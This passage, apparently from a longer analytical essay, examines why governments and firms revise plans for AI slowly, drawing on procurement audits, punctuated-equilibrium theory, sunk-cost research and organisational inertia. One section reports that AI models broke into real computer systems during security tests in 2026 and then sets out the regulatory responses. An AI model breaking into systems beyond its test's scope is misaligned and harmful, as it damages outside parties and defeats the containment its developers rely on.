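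All five also considered traditional purchasing too slow for AI. Senior leaders at VA said that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and that the approval process alone can take up to a year. By the time the contract is awarded, the original specification may describe products that suppliers no longer sell.

Agencies can buy systems faster, but some that did so had less control over their suppliers. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used an existing contract because a new one would have missed its deadlines, and then could not require the supplier to test the system after the award. The military imagery programme Maven started without well-defined requirements to get new tools quickly, and its managers later found that they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading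 AI companies, outside the usual procurement rules. GAO had earlier found that such agreements can reduce accountability and transparency.

Four of the agencies do not systematically record what they learn, because their policies do not require it. In January 2023, VA dropped an AI tool for suicide prevention that had not improved on existing ones enough to justify its cost. Staff did not document the lessons, although VA was buying other AI tools for the same purpose. Without that record, the next team can easily start from the same assumption.

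Some hesitation is sensible in this market. A senior official at the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's purchasing, compared today's AI suppliers to the search engines of the early 2000s. An agency that commits to one too early may end up with the equivalent of AltaVista just before Google takes over. The audit also lagged behind the market. It began in October 2024, and the newest of the 44 contracts and agreements that the auditors analysed was 14 months old when they published.

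### Why policy stays still and then jumps

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner use punctuated equilibrium theory to explain why governments that are usually slow sometimes move very fast. Specialist committees and agencies can follow many issues at once, but leaders can take up only a few. An issue that has not reached leaders gets little response even as the evidence mounts. Once it reaches them, it can go from neglected to urgent in weeks.

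Procedures add friction. A new law needs drafts, committees and several votes, so weak pressure for change has no effect until enough builds up to overcome all the obstacles at once. Suppose a problem adds 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 4 units of pressure over six years. A government without friction would make a small change every year. One that needs six units before it can act would do nothing for two years, make a change of six in the third, do nothing for two more, and make a change of seven in the sixth. Both make the same total change, but the second appears inactive for four years and seems to overreact in the other two.

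Researchers can test the theory by measuring the sizes of many policy changes. If governments responded in proportion to many small, independent pieces of news, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve, with plenty of moderate changes and almost no extreme ones. Scarce attention and friction should produce more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more enormous ones than a bell curve would.

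Budgets are convenient for this test because they put a number on every decision. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) examined budget changes in European and North American democracies, covering presidential and parliamentary systems and both national and local governments. The distribution of changes had a tall peak near zero and long tails, which the study described as a power law. Under a power law, each doubling in the size of a change divides its frequency by the same factor. Huge changes are rare, but far more common than they would be under a bell curve.

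Wars and recessions come suddenly, and a government that responded to them in perfect proportion would also have a jagged budget, so long tails do not prove that governments cause the bursts. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) therefore compared several institutions within each of three countries: the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In every country, the institutions where decisions took the most effort showed the most extreme mix of little change and large jumps. Outside events alone would not produce that order, because institutions in the same country face the same events.

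The bursts are well established, but the exact shape of the distribution is less certain, so the "general law" is not well established. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, retested 204 changes in US federal spending. By Fatke's figures, the largest was roughly 30 times the median change. Under a bell curve, a change that large would be some 20 standard deviations from the average and would in practice never happen. The data were consistent with a power law (*p* values were between 0.25 and 0.62, and the cut-off for ruling it out was 0.1). But other long-tailed curves fitted about equally well, and for total spending only 60 of the 204 changes were large enough to belong to the tail.

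The theory fits the history of the AI Act well. General-purpose models and undressing apps both existed for years with little response, until ChatGPT and the Grok scandal brought them to political leaders' attention. The theory is less useful for planning, because it describes the pattern of many changes but does not predict when a particular change will come.

### After the break-ins of summer 2026

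In the summer of 2026, AI models from several companies broke into real computer systems during security tests. This brought AI security to political leaders' attention, so the theory predicts that governments will act, starting with the steps that need the fewest approvals.

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that one attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, November 2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development.

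| Government | Step | Type | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Inquiry | Reported by mid-October |
| EU | Formal investigations | Inquiry | Planned |
| California | Case against OpenAI | Lawsuit | Filed |
| US Congress | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Introduced, not law |
| EU | Powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers | Rule | In force since 2 August |

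Only the last row lists a rule in force, and lawmakers had set its date two years before the break-ins. None of the other steps has changed what an AI company must do. Liu would count a formal investigation as a substantive response once it opens, but a revision lag ends only when a new rule applies.

The order of events fits the theory, but this is weak evidence because letters and lawsuits would come before laws under nearly any account of government. The size of whatever follows will be a better test. One sweeping law after several quiet months would support the theory, while a series of small adjustments in proportion to each new incident would weaken it.

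The EU's position also shows an advantage of slow legislation. Enforceable rules came 44 months after ChatGPT, but once the Commission had its powers, it could go from an incident to a possible formal investigation in about five months. Those powers may not cover this case, however. The act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption includes the tests in which the break-ins happened. If they are right, the EU will also have to revise the act's assumption that an AI model starts to endanger outsiders when a company releases it.

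### Governments that chose not to act

Some governments that look slow may have decided against new rules because they wanted growth or feared falling behind rivals. Their inaction would then be a policy choice rather than a lag.

A deliberate decision usually leaves a record. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. *Winning the Race*, the plan the White House published in July 2025, aimed to speed up AI innovation and adoption. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the most powerful models in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. These governments had considered the matter before deciding. Trump's revocation took a single day, so friction poorly explains why there has been no federal reporting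 rule since then.

The digital omnibus is harder to classify. In *EU AI Act implementation*, an article for the AI research project ALFIE, the public policy professor Philip Haynes connects the changes to a debate about balancing innovation and competitiveness with public protection. Some of the changes clearly have little to do with late standards. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support such learning. Medium-sized companies get concessions that used to be for small ones, and AI in machinery moves largely to a separate law. Late standards are not a full excuse for the postponement either, because the act allowed the Commission to write its own common specifications if the standards bodies failed to deliver.

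On the other hand, no harmonised standards existed in August 2026, and many countries had been late to set up their supervisory authorities. A Commission with no interest in competitiveness would have faced the same problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act too demanding and had hoped for real cuts. The omnibus talked at length about protecting competitiveness, but in Raposo's view its changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mostly gave Brussels more time. If the EU had firmly chosen growth over regulation, it would probably have cut the high-risk requirements much further instead of mainly postponing them. The postponement seems to have been a response to real delays, made easier to accept by competitiveness concerns.

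Choice explains much less of the slowness in defence budgets and procurement. The members of the defence commission wanted faster adoption of new technology, largely to keep up with China, and so did many of the officials and suppliers they heard from. The officials who told GAO about two-year contracts were trying to buy AI.

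## Sunk investment and commitment to earlier decisions

Slow budgets and contracts hold back institutions that want to change their plans. Others may not want to change, because they have already spent heavily on the old plan or because the people in charge chose it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment: people put more resources into a failing course because they have already invested in it or are responsible for it. This is a popular explanation for projects that continue despite bad news, but it is hard to prove because an institution with good reasons to continue looks much the same from outside.

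### When past spending should count

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that an institution has already spent and cannot recover. It should not affect a decision, because it is the same whichever option the institution picks. A switching cost is a future cost of changing course, such as a cancellation fee, and it should affect the decision because the institution can avoid it by keeping the old plan.

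Suppose a northern and a southern pensions agency have each spent $20 million on a half-built payment system and need another $15 million to finish it. A new AI model could build an equally good system for $4 million. The northern agency could switch easily. The southern one would have to pay off a supplier, convert forty years of records and keep its old system running for an extra year.

| | Northern agency | Southern agency |
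|---|---|---|
| Already spent | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost to finish | $15 million | $15 million |
| Cost of the AI-built system | $4 million | $4 million |
| Switching costs | $3 million | $14 million |
| Total cost of changing over | $7 million | $18 million |
| Better choice | Abandon, which saves $8 million | Finish, which saves $3 million |

Adding the $20 million to both options would not change either agency's answer. The northern agency would compare $27 million with $35 million, and the southern agency would compare $38 million with $35 million.

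Past work can still matter by reducing the cost of what remains. If the southern agency had not started, its own system would have cost $35 million, and the AI-built one would have been the better buy. It should now finish its own system because only $15 million is left to pay. A manager who argues that a project is too far along to stop may be making a sound point about future costs, or may just be reluctant to write off past spending.

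The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analysed a different reason to hesitate in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). When a decision is hard to reverse and its outcome is uncertain, deciding now gives up the chance to learn more first. A simple comparison of costs leaves out the value of that chance.

Suppose the northern agency is only 70 percent sure that the AI-built system will work. If it changes over and the system fails, it will have to revive the old project with a new team for $20 million. Alternatively, it can pause for a trial that costs $2 million, including the team's wages, and settles the question. The expected costs are:

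- Finish the old system: $15 million
- Change over now: 7 + 0.3 × 20 = $13 million
- Run the trial first: 2 + 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 15 = $11.4 million

The trial is the best option, although switching immediately would still be better than finishing the old project. If the trial cost more than $3.6 million, the agency should skip it. The trial would also be nearly worthless if the agency could return to the old project for the original $15 million, since switching now would then cost $11.5 million on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only when the decision is hard to undo and the institution will learn something in the meantime. An agency benefits less from waiting if it keeps building the old system, because it is still spending money on an option it may drop.

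Dixit and Pindyck apply the same reasoning to closing a business. A company can sensibly keep a loss-making mine open if prices may recover and reopening it would be expensive. Continuing after bad news is therefore not enough to show escalation of commitment.

### The classic experiments

Experiments can separate these reasons, because the experimenter controls what people have spent and what they stand to gain. In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play the role of a company's finance chief. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million, and the other half read that someone else had chosen. All the students then learned how both divisions had done over the next five years, and split another $20 million between the divisions.

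Students who had picked a division that later failed gave it about $13 million. The other three groups gave the originally chosen division roughly $8 million to $9.5 million. Students who had inherited a failing division saw the same bad figures but gave less, so the figures alone do not explain the extra money. Staw concluded that people invest more to justify their own earlier choice.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether past spending alone affects people's choices. They asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip.

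They also ran a field experiment at a university theatre. People who came to buy a $15 season ticket randomly received no discount, $2 off or $7 off. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the buyers made real choices with their own money.

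The study's best-known scenario is closer to an institution's problem. An airline company is developing a plane that radar can't detect when a competitor starts selling a better one. When the company had already spent $10 million and the project was 90 percent complete, 41 of 48 students said they would spend the remaining 10 percent of the funds to finish it. In another version, an employee suggested starting such a project with the company's last $1 million, and 10 of 60 students agreed.

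The two versions differ in more than sunk cost. In the first, a final $1 million completes a $10 million plane, while in the second, $1 million has to pay for the whole plane. Arkes and Blumer realised that students might expect a $1 million plane to be poor, so they ran the second version again with a $10 million budget and got the same 10 out of 60. But that also made the new project ten times as expensive. Neither form of the second version offered a $10 million plane for $1 million, so some of the students who wanted to finish the plane in the first version may have been responding to the low remaining cost, as the southern agency should.

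In a later test, about a third of students chose the expensive ski trip whether or not they had studied economics, including in a group that had covered sunk costs in class that semester.

### Whether the findings hold up

Staw's result has proved hard to reproduce. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) gave his scenario to 365 Polish speakers, about 50 percent more people than in the original study. Participants gave more money to successful divisions than to failing ones, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. However, Białek and colleagues left out a step in which Staw's students wrote a short defence of their choice. If people escalate to justify themselves, that step could matter a good deal.

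The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in the replication database of FORRT, an academic network, lists this attempt as failed and another, from 2022, as mixed. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. In an economics experiment, *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) found that people did react differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they were responsible for the investment. Responsibility seems to matter under some conditions, but nobody has identified those conditions precisely enough to predict when an official will refuse to change an earlier decision.

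The evidence on sunk costs is stronger. A 2015 meta-analysis of about 100 effect sizes found an average effect of half a standard deviation. The effect was 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and 0.44 for decisions about continuing a project, though the difference could easily be due to chance. An effect of 0.44 means that a randomly chosen person with sunk costs will be keener to continue than a randomly chosen person without them about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

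The effect of having paid for a ticket faded over time, as it did in the theatre, but in projects the effect was larger when more time had passed. Long projects also accumulate effort, and their managers have had longer to become attached to them, so the meta-analysis cannot show how much of the larger effect was due to money.

Studies with real stakes have given mixed results. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for one better in every respect, and 23 percent kept the one they had earned. About a third of this effect came from the general tendency to overvalue things one owns. But a large field experiment in Zambia by Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) found no consistent sign that households used a water purifier more when they had paid more for it. There is also doubt about whether the mental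 effort people have spent influences them as spent money does. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) recount that several direct attempts to replicate one such effect failed. A researcher who has spent years learning a specialised method may defend it for reasons other than sunk cost, including that the skill is still useful.

### Why people carry on

Arkes and Blumer thought that people stick with an investment because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted money. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a later replication project, gives this idea some support. It reproduced the results of two of three earlier studies in which people made worse choices to avoid waste.

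Prospect theory, an influential account of how people judge gains and losses, offers another explanation: each further loss hurts less than the one before. In a standard version, displeasure is proportional to the amount lost raised to the power of 0.88. If losing a first million dollars causes 1 unit of displeasure, going from $10 million lost to $11 million adds only 0.66. Someone who has already lost $10 million is therefore about a third less bothered by risking another million than someone who has lost nothing. Stopping also turns a possible loss into a certain one, which people particularly dislike.

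Persistence can be good for a person's career. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reported three experiments with 3,888 participants, who considered decision-makers more trustworthy when they escalated their commitment to an earlier decision, and entrusted them with 29 percent more money. A minister who cancels a failing programme may save public money and still look unreliable. Unlike the money already spent, this harm to the minister's reputation lies in the future, so it can be rational for the minister to carry on even when that is bad for the institution.

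Sunk cost is only one of many causes researchers have proposed for sticking with a failing plan. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of more than 35 years of research, compared the competing theories, including sunk cost. When an institution sticks with a failing plan, an observer therefore can't assume that sunk cost was the decisive cause.

### From students to institutions

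Experimenters assign past spending at random, so they can show that it changes people's choices, but not how often it changes an institution's. Most participants were students who spent a few minutes making decisions about imaginary money. In the 2015 meta-analysis, only three of the samples used to study continuing projects consisted of non-students with a good knowledge of economics.

Institutions also decide differently from individuals. A board or an auditor can overrule a manager who has become attached to a project, which would weaken the sunk cost effect. But a whole department may owe its jobs to the project and defend it together. Some organisations keep funding a programme mainly because they funded it last year, without anyone thinking about what they have already spent. This habit is known as resource rigidity.

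In laboratory scenarios, the experimenter usually makes it clear that the project is failing, whereas in real life people often disagree about whether it is. To show that a sunk cost delayed a revision, an investigator would need to know what the institution expected to spend and gain from then on, and to find that it carried on even though stopping would have been better by those estimates.

Even when people explicitly cite past spending as a reason to continue a project, it may not be what motivates them. In 1981 the US Senate debated whether to stop work on the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project. Senator Jeremiah Denton made a clear sunk-cost argument, saying that ending a project with $1.1 billion already invested would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". But Denton represented Alabama, which stood to benefit from the canal. Arkes and Blumer acknowledge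 that the canal's supporters may have had other motives, and suggest that the supporters chose the sunk-cost argument because they expected it to persuade.

### Changing the reviewer and other remedies

The usual advice is to have someone other than the original decision-maker review the project. *Vicarious entrapment* summarises the earlier experiments behind this advice, in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. In 1987 Staw and Jerry Ross recommended such reviews to managers. They also advised companies to reassure managers whose decisions had turned out badly, so that they would feel less need to prove themselves right.

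*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested both ideas on 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience. In the scenario, the firm had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget on winning a customer who now seemed likely to buy elsewhere. Participants could stop or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20 percent chance of getting the full $100,000 back. That chance is worth $20,000 on average, half of what it costs, so they should have stopped.

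Some participants read that they had approved the budget, and others read that a predecessor had. The feedback called the earlier judgement either good or poor.

| Who approved the budget | Feedback | Chose to continue |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Good judgement | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| The participant | Poor judgement | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | Good judgement | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| A predecessor | Poor judgement | 15 of 30 (50%) |

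Overall, half of the people responsible for the original decision continued, compared with 45 percent of the newcomers. Newcomers were less likely to continue than the original managers when those managers had received reassurance, but more likely when they had received criticism. Reassurance made the responsible managers see less risk in continuing. Dunegan and colleagues suggest that a firm may do better to keep the original manager and be blunt about the results. The evidence for this is limited, because the study covers one firm and one imaginary sale, and the wording of the choices changed along with the feedback. But the study uses experienced staff, which few others do, and it gives little reason to expect that a new reviewer alone will help much.

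*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) suggests that people who chose a project may keep investing in it because they like it, rather than because they are responsible for it. People who choose a project usually like it, while those who inherit it include both supporters and sceptics. In two experiments, newcomers who preferred the project reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it, and responsibility made no further difference. If that is right, a reviewer's opinion of a plan matters more than whether they approved it, and an agency gains little by handing the review of its software programme to someone new who also favours the programme.

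Another idea is to judge managers on how carefully they decide instead of on how the project turns out. Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that this reduced escalation. But FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, which failed even though the researchers kept the materials and procedure as close to the original as they could.

The way an institution words the decision may also affect whether it continues a project. *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* (Feldman and Wong, 2018) used a version of the radar scenario in which half the participants had to act to continue the project and half had to act to stop it. Participants were more willing to continue when continuing was the action, apparently because people want to do something after bad news. In the first experiment, their willingness averaged 57 out of 100, compared with 40 when stopping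 was the action. The gap was smaller in later experiments and averaged 0.37 standard deviations across all four.

This complicates the common proposal to make programmes expire unless someone renews them. People in these experiments were more willing to continue when continuing required them to act, as renewal does. But the participants had to decide whether to continue, whereas a real programme with automatic funding can run for years before anyone considers stopping it. A renewal date may still be worthwhile because it forces a decision, even if it makes people slightly more likely to continue.

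### Apple's new Siri

On 10 June 2024 Apple announced a more personal version of Siri, its voice assistant, that would draw on a user's messages and emails and carry out tasks across apps. Apple advertised these features to sell the iPhone 16 that autumn. On 7 March 2025 it admitted that they would take longer than it had thought, and on 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models.

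The two announcements were 19 months apart, and the full revision lag was longer still.

The public evidence does not establish that Apple held on to its own technology because it had invested so much in it. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told journalists in June 2025 that the company had begun with one design for the new Siri and had a second, more ambitious one in mind. Engineers could have kept working on the first, but Federighi said it would not have met Apple's standards, so the company moved to the second that spring. His explanation concerns future quality rather than past investment, but he was defending the company, and the months of work on the first design could reflect either escalating commitment or ordinary debugging.

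Apple has not published what the first design cost, so outsiders cannot compare the money spent with the money still needed. The known facts about its budget suggest caution, if anything. *The New York Times* reported in April 2025 that Apple's finance chief had cut back a planned increase in spending on AI chips two years earlier. Bloomberg reported that the Google deal costs about $1 billion a year, while Apple spends more than $30 billion a year on research and development.

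Apple also faced switching costs that gave it sound reasons to hesitate. Relying on a rival for a central feature is risky, and sending personal messages to another company's servers would have undermined Apple's privacy promises. The January agreement reduced the privacy problem by keeping the new models on Apple's own devices and servers. Apple did not refuse outside technology on principle, since it had let Siri pass some questions to ChatGPT from December 2024.

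The change of leadership loosely fits the research on new reviewers. In March 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple had moved Siri from its AI chief, John Giannandrea, to Mike Rockwell, who had led the development of its headset. By the end of June, it reported that Rockwell and Federighi had started testing other companies' models. But Apple had announced the delay before the leadership change was reported, and Federighi had helped present the original plan in 2024. The move to Google therefore involved one newcomer and one executive already committed to the original plan.

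### The Edinburgh supercomputer

Past spending does not always protect a project. The British government, for example, cancelled the supercomputer it had promised to Edinburgh. It was to be the country's first "exascale" computer, able to do a billion billion calculations a second, for AI and other research.

| Date | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Conservative government chooses Edinburgh as the site | £800 million |
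| August 2024 | The new Labour government withdraws the funding | £800 million |
| June 2025 | The same Labour government promises a national supercomputer in Edinburgh | Up to £750 million |

By August 2024 the University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for a planned supercomputer. The UK government cancelled the supercomputer anyway, along with £500 million for other AI computing.

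The case is weaker evidence against the sunk-cost effect than it seems, because the Treasury had sunk very little into the project. The £31 million was only about 4 percent of the planned total, and the university had spent it, whereas ministers made the decision. The ministers said their predecessors had promised the £800 million without setting the money aside, which the Conservatives disputed.

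Labour ministers had not made the original promise either, so Staw's theory would predict that they'd find it easy to drop. However, a new government that wants to save money has good reason to start by cutting large projects that have barely begun, whoever chose them. Both explanations predict the cancellation, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Ministers gave a budgetary reason, and there is no sign that they thought a change in AI had made the computer unnecessary.

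The revival is more informative about commitment. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, held the same posts in August 2024 and June 2025, so they reversed their own decision within ten months, which shows they do not always defend their earlier choices. In January 2025, the government had accepted a recommendation to expand public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold by 2030, which made the cancellation harder to defend.

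The finished building may have helped Edinburgh's case, and reasonably so, because a different site would have needed its own. But ministers emphasised the benefits to research and economic growth, and there is no public evidence that the £31 million decided the matter. The timing probably had more to do with the government's budget cycle. Reeves confirmed the new money in the June 2025 spending review, which set departments' budgets for the next several years.

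## Routines and structures that resist change

A plan can be hard to change even when nobody defends it and it has no sunk costs, because many people have arranged their daily work around it. In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that this difficulty comes from the same qualities that help organisations survive. They called it structural inertia, an organisation's resistance to changing core features such as its goals, authority structure and main technology.

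### How selection produces inertia

Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, set out the argument before testing it. It has five steps:

1. Formal organisations have two advantages over looser groups of people. They are reliable, so customers get what they expect on time, and they are accountable, so they can document how they spent money and why they made a decision.
2. Customers, investors and members favour organisations with these qualities, sometimes even over more efficient ones. Organisations without them are more likely to fail.
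3. An organisation can be reliable and accountable only if its structure stays much the same from day to day. It achieves this by formalising its goals and standardising its routines.
4. Formal goals and standard routines also make the organisation hard to change, partly because its members defend arrangements that protect their interests.
5. As less reliable organisations fail, the ones that remain tend to be those that resist change.

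Eastern Airlines guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle service, which meant keeping spare aircraft ready. On 12 June 1961, one passenger did not fit on the scheduled flight, and Eastern sent a second plane for that person alone. The airline lost money on the flight, but the publicity was worth more than the loss.

The fifth step does not require any organisation to become more rigid. Suppose an industry has 50 rigid companies and 50 flexible ones, and that each year 5 percent of the rigid ones and 15 percent of the flexible ones fail. After ten years, about 30 rigid companies and 10 flexible ones remain. The rigid companies' share of the industry has risen from half to three quarters, even though no company has changed how it operates.

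Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, later proved a formal version of the argument that selection favours inertia. In their model, the median level of inertia rises over time if no new organisations join the population. Selection favours inertia more strongly when an organisation's parts depend on each other in intricate ways and its managers can't see those connections well. The proof shows that the argument is consistent, but not that real industries behave this way.

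Hannan and Freeman defined an organisation as having high inertia if it reorganises much more slowly than the conditions around it change. By that definition, an insurer that keeps reorganising at the same pace becomes more inert as AI advances faster. The theory also does not guarantee that inertia will remain useful. Today's large insurers survived under past conditions, before software could write a claims decision.

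The theory separates an organisation's core features from peripheral ones, which are easier to change. The core features are its goals, forms of authority, main technology and the kinds of customers it serves. The insurer can give its staff a chatbot without changing much of this core, but letting AI decide claims would change its main technology and probably its lines of authority. The theory therefore predicts that it will make that change much later, if at all.

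Two further predictions are that older and larger organisations change their core less often, and that changing the core makes failure more likely because it disrupts the reliability customers expect. If the second prediction is right, revising plans slowly sometimes protects an organisation from failure.

### The test on American airlines

Kelly and Amburgey tested these predictions using data on US airlines from 1962 to 1985. Until deregulation in October 1978, a federal board controlled which airlines could enter the industry and what they could charge. If organisations respond to large changes around them, airlines should have changed strategy more often after that.

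The study covered 136 of the 178 airlines that had received certificates, leaving out 42 for which there was too little data on size. It tracked four changes in strategy: going from carrying one product, such as passengers, to carrying several; going from several to one; diversifying by buying other businesses; and selling such businesses. Kelly and Amburgey recorded 89 of these changes and 62 failures, and estimated how deregulation, age, size and past changes affected the rate of each.

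Deregulation did not make any of the four changes more likely, and it made buying and selling other businesses less likely. Older airlines were less likely to make two of the four changes, as the theory predicts, while size had only a weak effect. None of the four changes significantly affected an airline's chance of failing, which contradicts the theory's prediction that changing the core is risky.

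That last result is uncertain. Selling off other businesses appeared to raise the risk of failure, but the estimate was 0.72 with a standard error of 0.56, so the data are compatible with anything from no added risk to a large increase. The study also left out the airlines' best-known responses to deregulation, including hub-and-spoke routes, complicated fares and frequent-flyer schemes. Kelly and Amburgey acknowledge this gap, which means the airlines may have adapted a good deal in ways the study did not count.

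Kelly and Amburgey review earlier studies of other organisations, which also had mixed results. Jitendra Singh and colleagues studied voluntary organisations in Toronto, Joel Baum studied the city's day care centres, and Heather Haveman studied savings and loan associations in California.

| Study | Did a change in conditions lead to more core changes? | Did older organisations change less? | Did core changes make failure more likely? |
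|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, voluntary organisations | Yes | No, they changed more | 2 of 4 kinds did |
| Baum, day care centres | No, fewer | No, they changed more | Not reported |
| Haveman, savings and loans | Not reported | Not reported | 3 of 8 kinds did |
| Kelly and Amburgey, airlines | No, and fewer of some kinds | Yes, for 2 of 4 kinds | 0 of 4 kinds did |

Only 5 of the 16 kinds of core change in the last column made failure more likely. Some of these changes are evidently dangerous, but the results fall well short of justifying a manager's refusal to make any of them for the sake of survival.

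For all four kinds of change, an airline that had made one before was more likely to make the same kind again. This was the clearest finding on airlines, and Hannan and Freeman had not predicted it. Kelly and Amburgey call this momentum, and suggest that an organisation can be inert even while it is changing, if it keeps extending its old trends after conditions have shifted. A company that responded to the last three technologies by outsourcing work may well outsource again when AI makes it cheaper to keep the work in-house. Part of the pattern could have a simpler cause, since an airline that profits from buying other companies has good reason to keep buying them.

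### Newspapers and the internet

Hannan and Freeman's theory barely covers which parts of a response get stuck. Clark Gilbert, then at Harvard Business School, examined this in a 2005 study of how newspapers responded to digital media. He compared eight American newspapers, using interviews and company records. He distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to move money and people, from routine rigidity, a failure to change the processes for using them.

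Resource rigidity delays the fourth of the five steps in a revision, which is moving money and people. Routine rigidity delays the fifth, which is putting the new plan into force. An observer who looks only at budgets will miss routine rigidity.

Gilbert found that a sense of threat affected the two in opposite ways. According to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a business school's digest of the research, he considered it both necessary and sufficient for overcoming resource rigidity. Newspapers began to spend seriously on the internet once managers feared for their existing business. But the same fear made their routines more rigid, in three ways:

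- **Authority contracted.** Senior managers took decisions away from the people who were running the online business.
- **Experiments shrank.** With a lot of money at stake and little time, managers committed to one plan instead of trying several small ones.
- **The old model was the template.** Newspapers put their printed stories on a website and sold advertising much as they did in print, instead of finding out what the new medium was good for.

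An insurer that feels threatened by AI could respond in the same way. Its board approves a large budget, head office picks one supplier, and every branch uses the new tool to draft the same letters as before, which the same three managers still have to approve. Spending on AI would rise quickly while the work hardly changed.

Gilbert proposed putting the new business in a separate unit. The parent company could still see the internet as a threat, and so keep funding the unit, while the unit treated it as an opportunity and experimented. In *Change in the presence of residual fit* (2006), Gilbert studied one newspaper organisation in more detail and found that the two views could coexist within it. Neither study shows how much the separation itself achieved. Newspapers that set up separate units may also have had more imaginative managers, and eight cases are too few to rule that out.

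### What the replication changed

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, repeated Gilbert's study with German book retailers facing online sales and with European mobile phone companies. They found cases that did not fit his theory and concluded that he had combined two separate questions: whether managers expect a gain or a loss, and how much control they think they have.

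| Managers expect | Their sense of control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A loss | Moderate | The company moves money and people |
| A loss | Low | Money stays where it is, and routines can become more rigid too |
| A gain that matters a lot to the company | Strong | The company can move money and people |

A sense of threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to invest. A translation agency has little reason to invest if it is convinced that AI will destroy its business whatever it does. An agency that sees a large new market within reach may invest without any fear, a case missing from Gilbert's account.

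The replication supports separate units, but for a somewhat different reason. König and colleagues found that people in such a unit develop their own identity, so they see more to gain and feel more in control. If that is right, a unit that has its own name but still needs head office's approval for every decision would probably achieve little.

FORRT's replication database lists the result of *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* as mixed. The distinction between money and routines held up, but the simple rule about threats did not. König and colleagues also worked from case comparisons, so their more detailed rule needs to be tested on companies that weren't used to develop it.

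*Threat Rigidity or Threat Action*, a paper on how established companies face new technologies, argues, contrary to the usual view, that these companies respond rationally, actively and innovatively, even when they seem to be clinging to a doomed technology. Nobody knows in advance how far the old technology can still improve or how good the new one will be. A bookseller that renovated its shops in 2000 looks foolish now but may have made a reasonable bet at the time.

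### How companies use AI

Companies that buy AI rather than develop it have adopted it quickly. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that in the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The share jumped to about 18 percent when the bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function. By December 2026 it had reached 25 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

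Businesses are also using AI more than they expected. Lichtenberg reports that use is now 2.3 percentage points higher than they predicted six months earlier, so their mid-2026 prediction was about 22.7 percent. A general refusal to try the technology is therefore not what is holding companies back.

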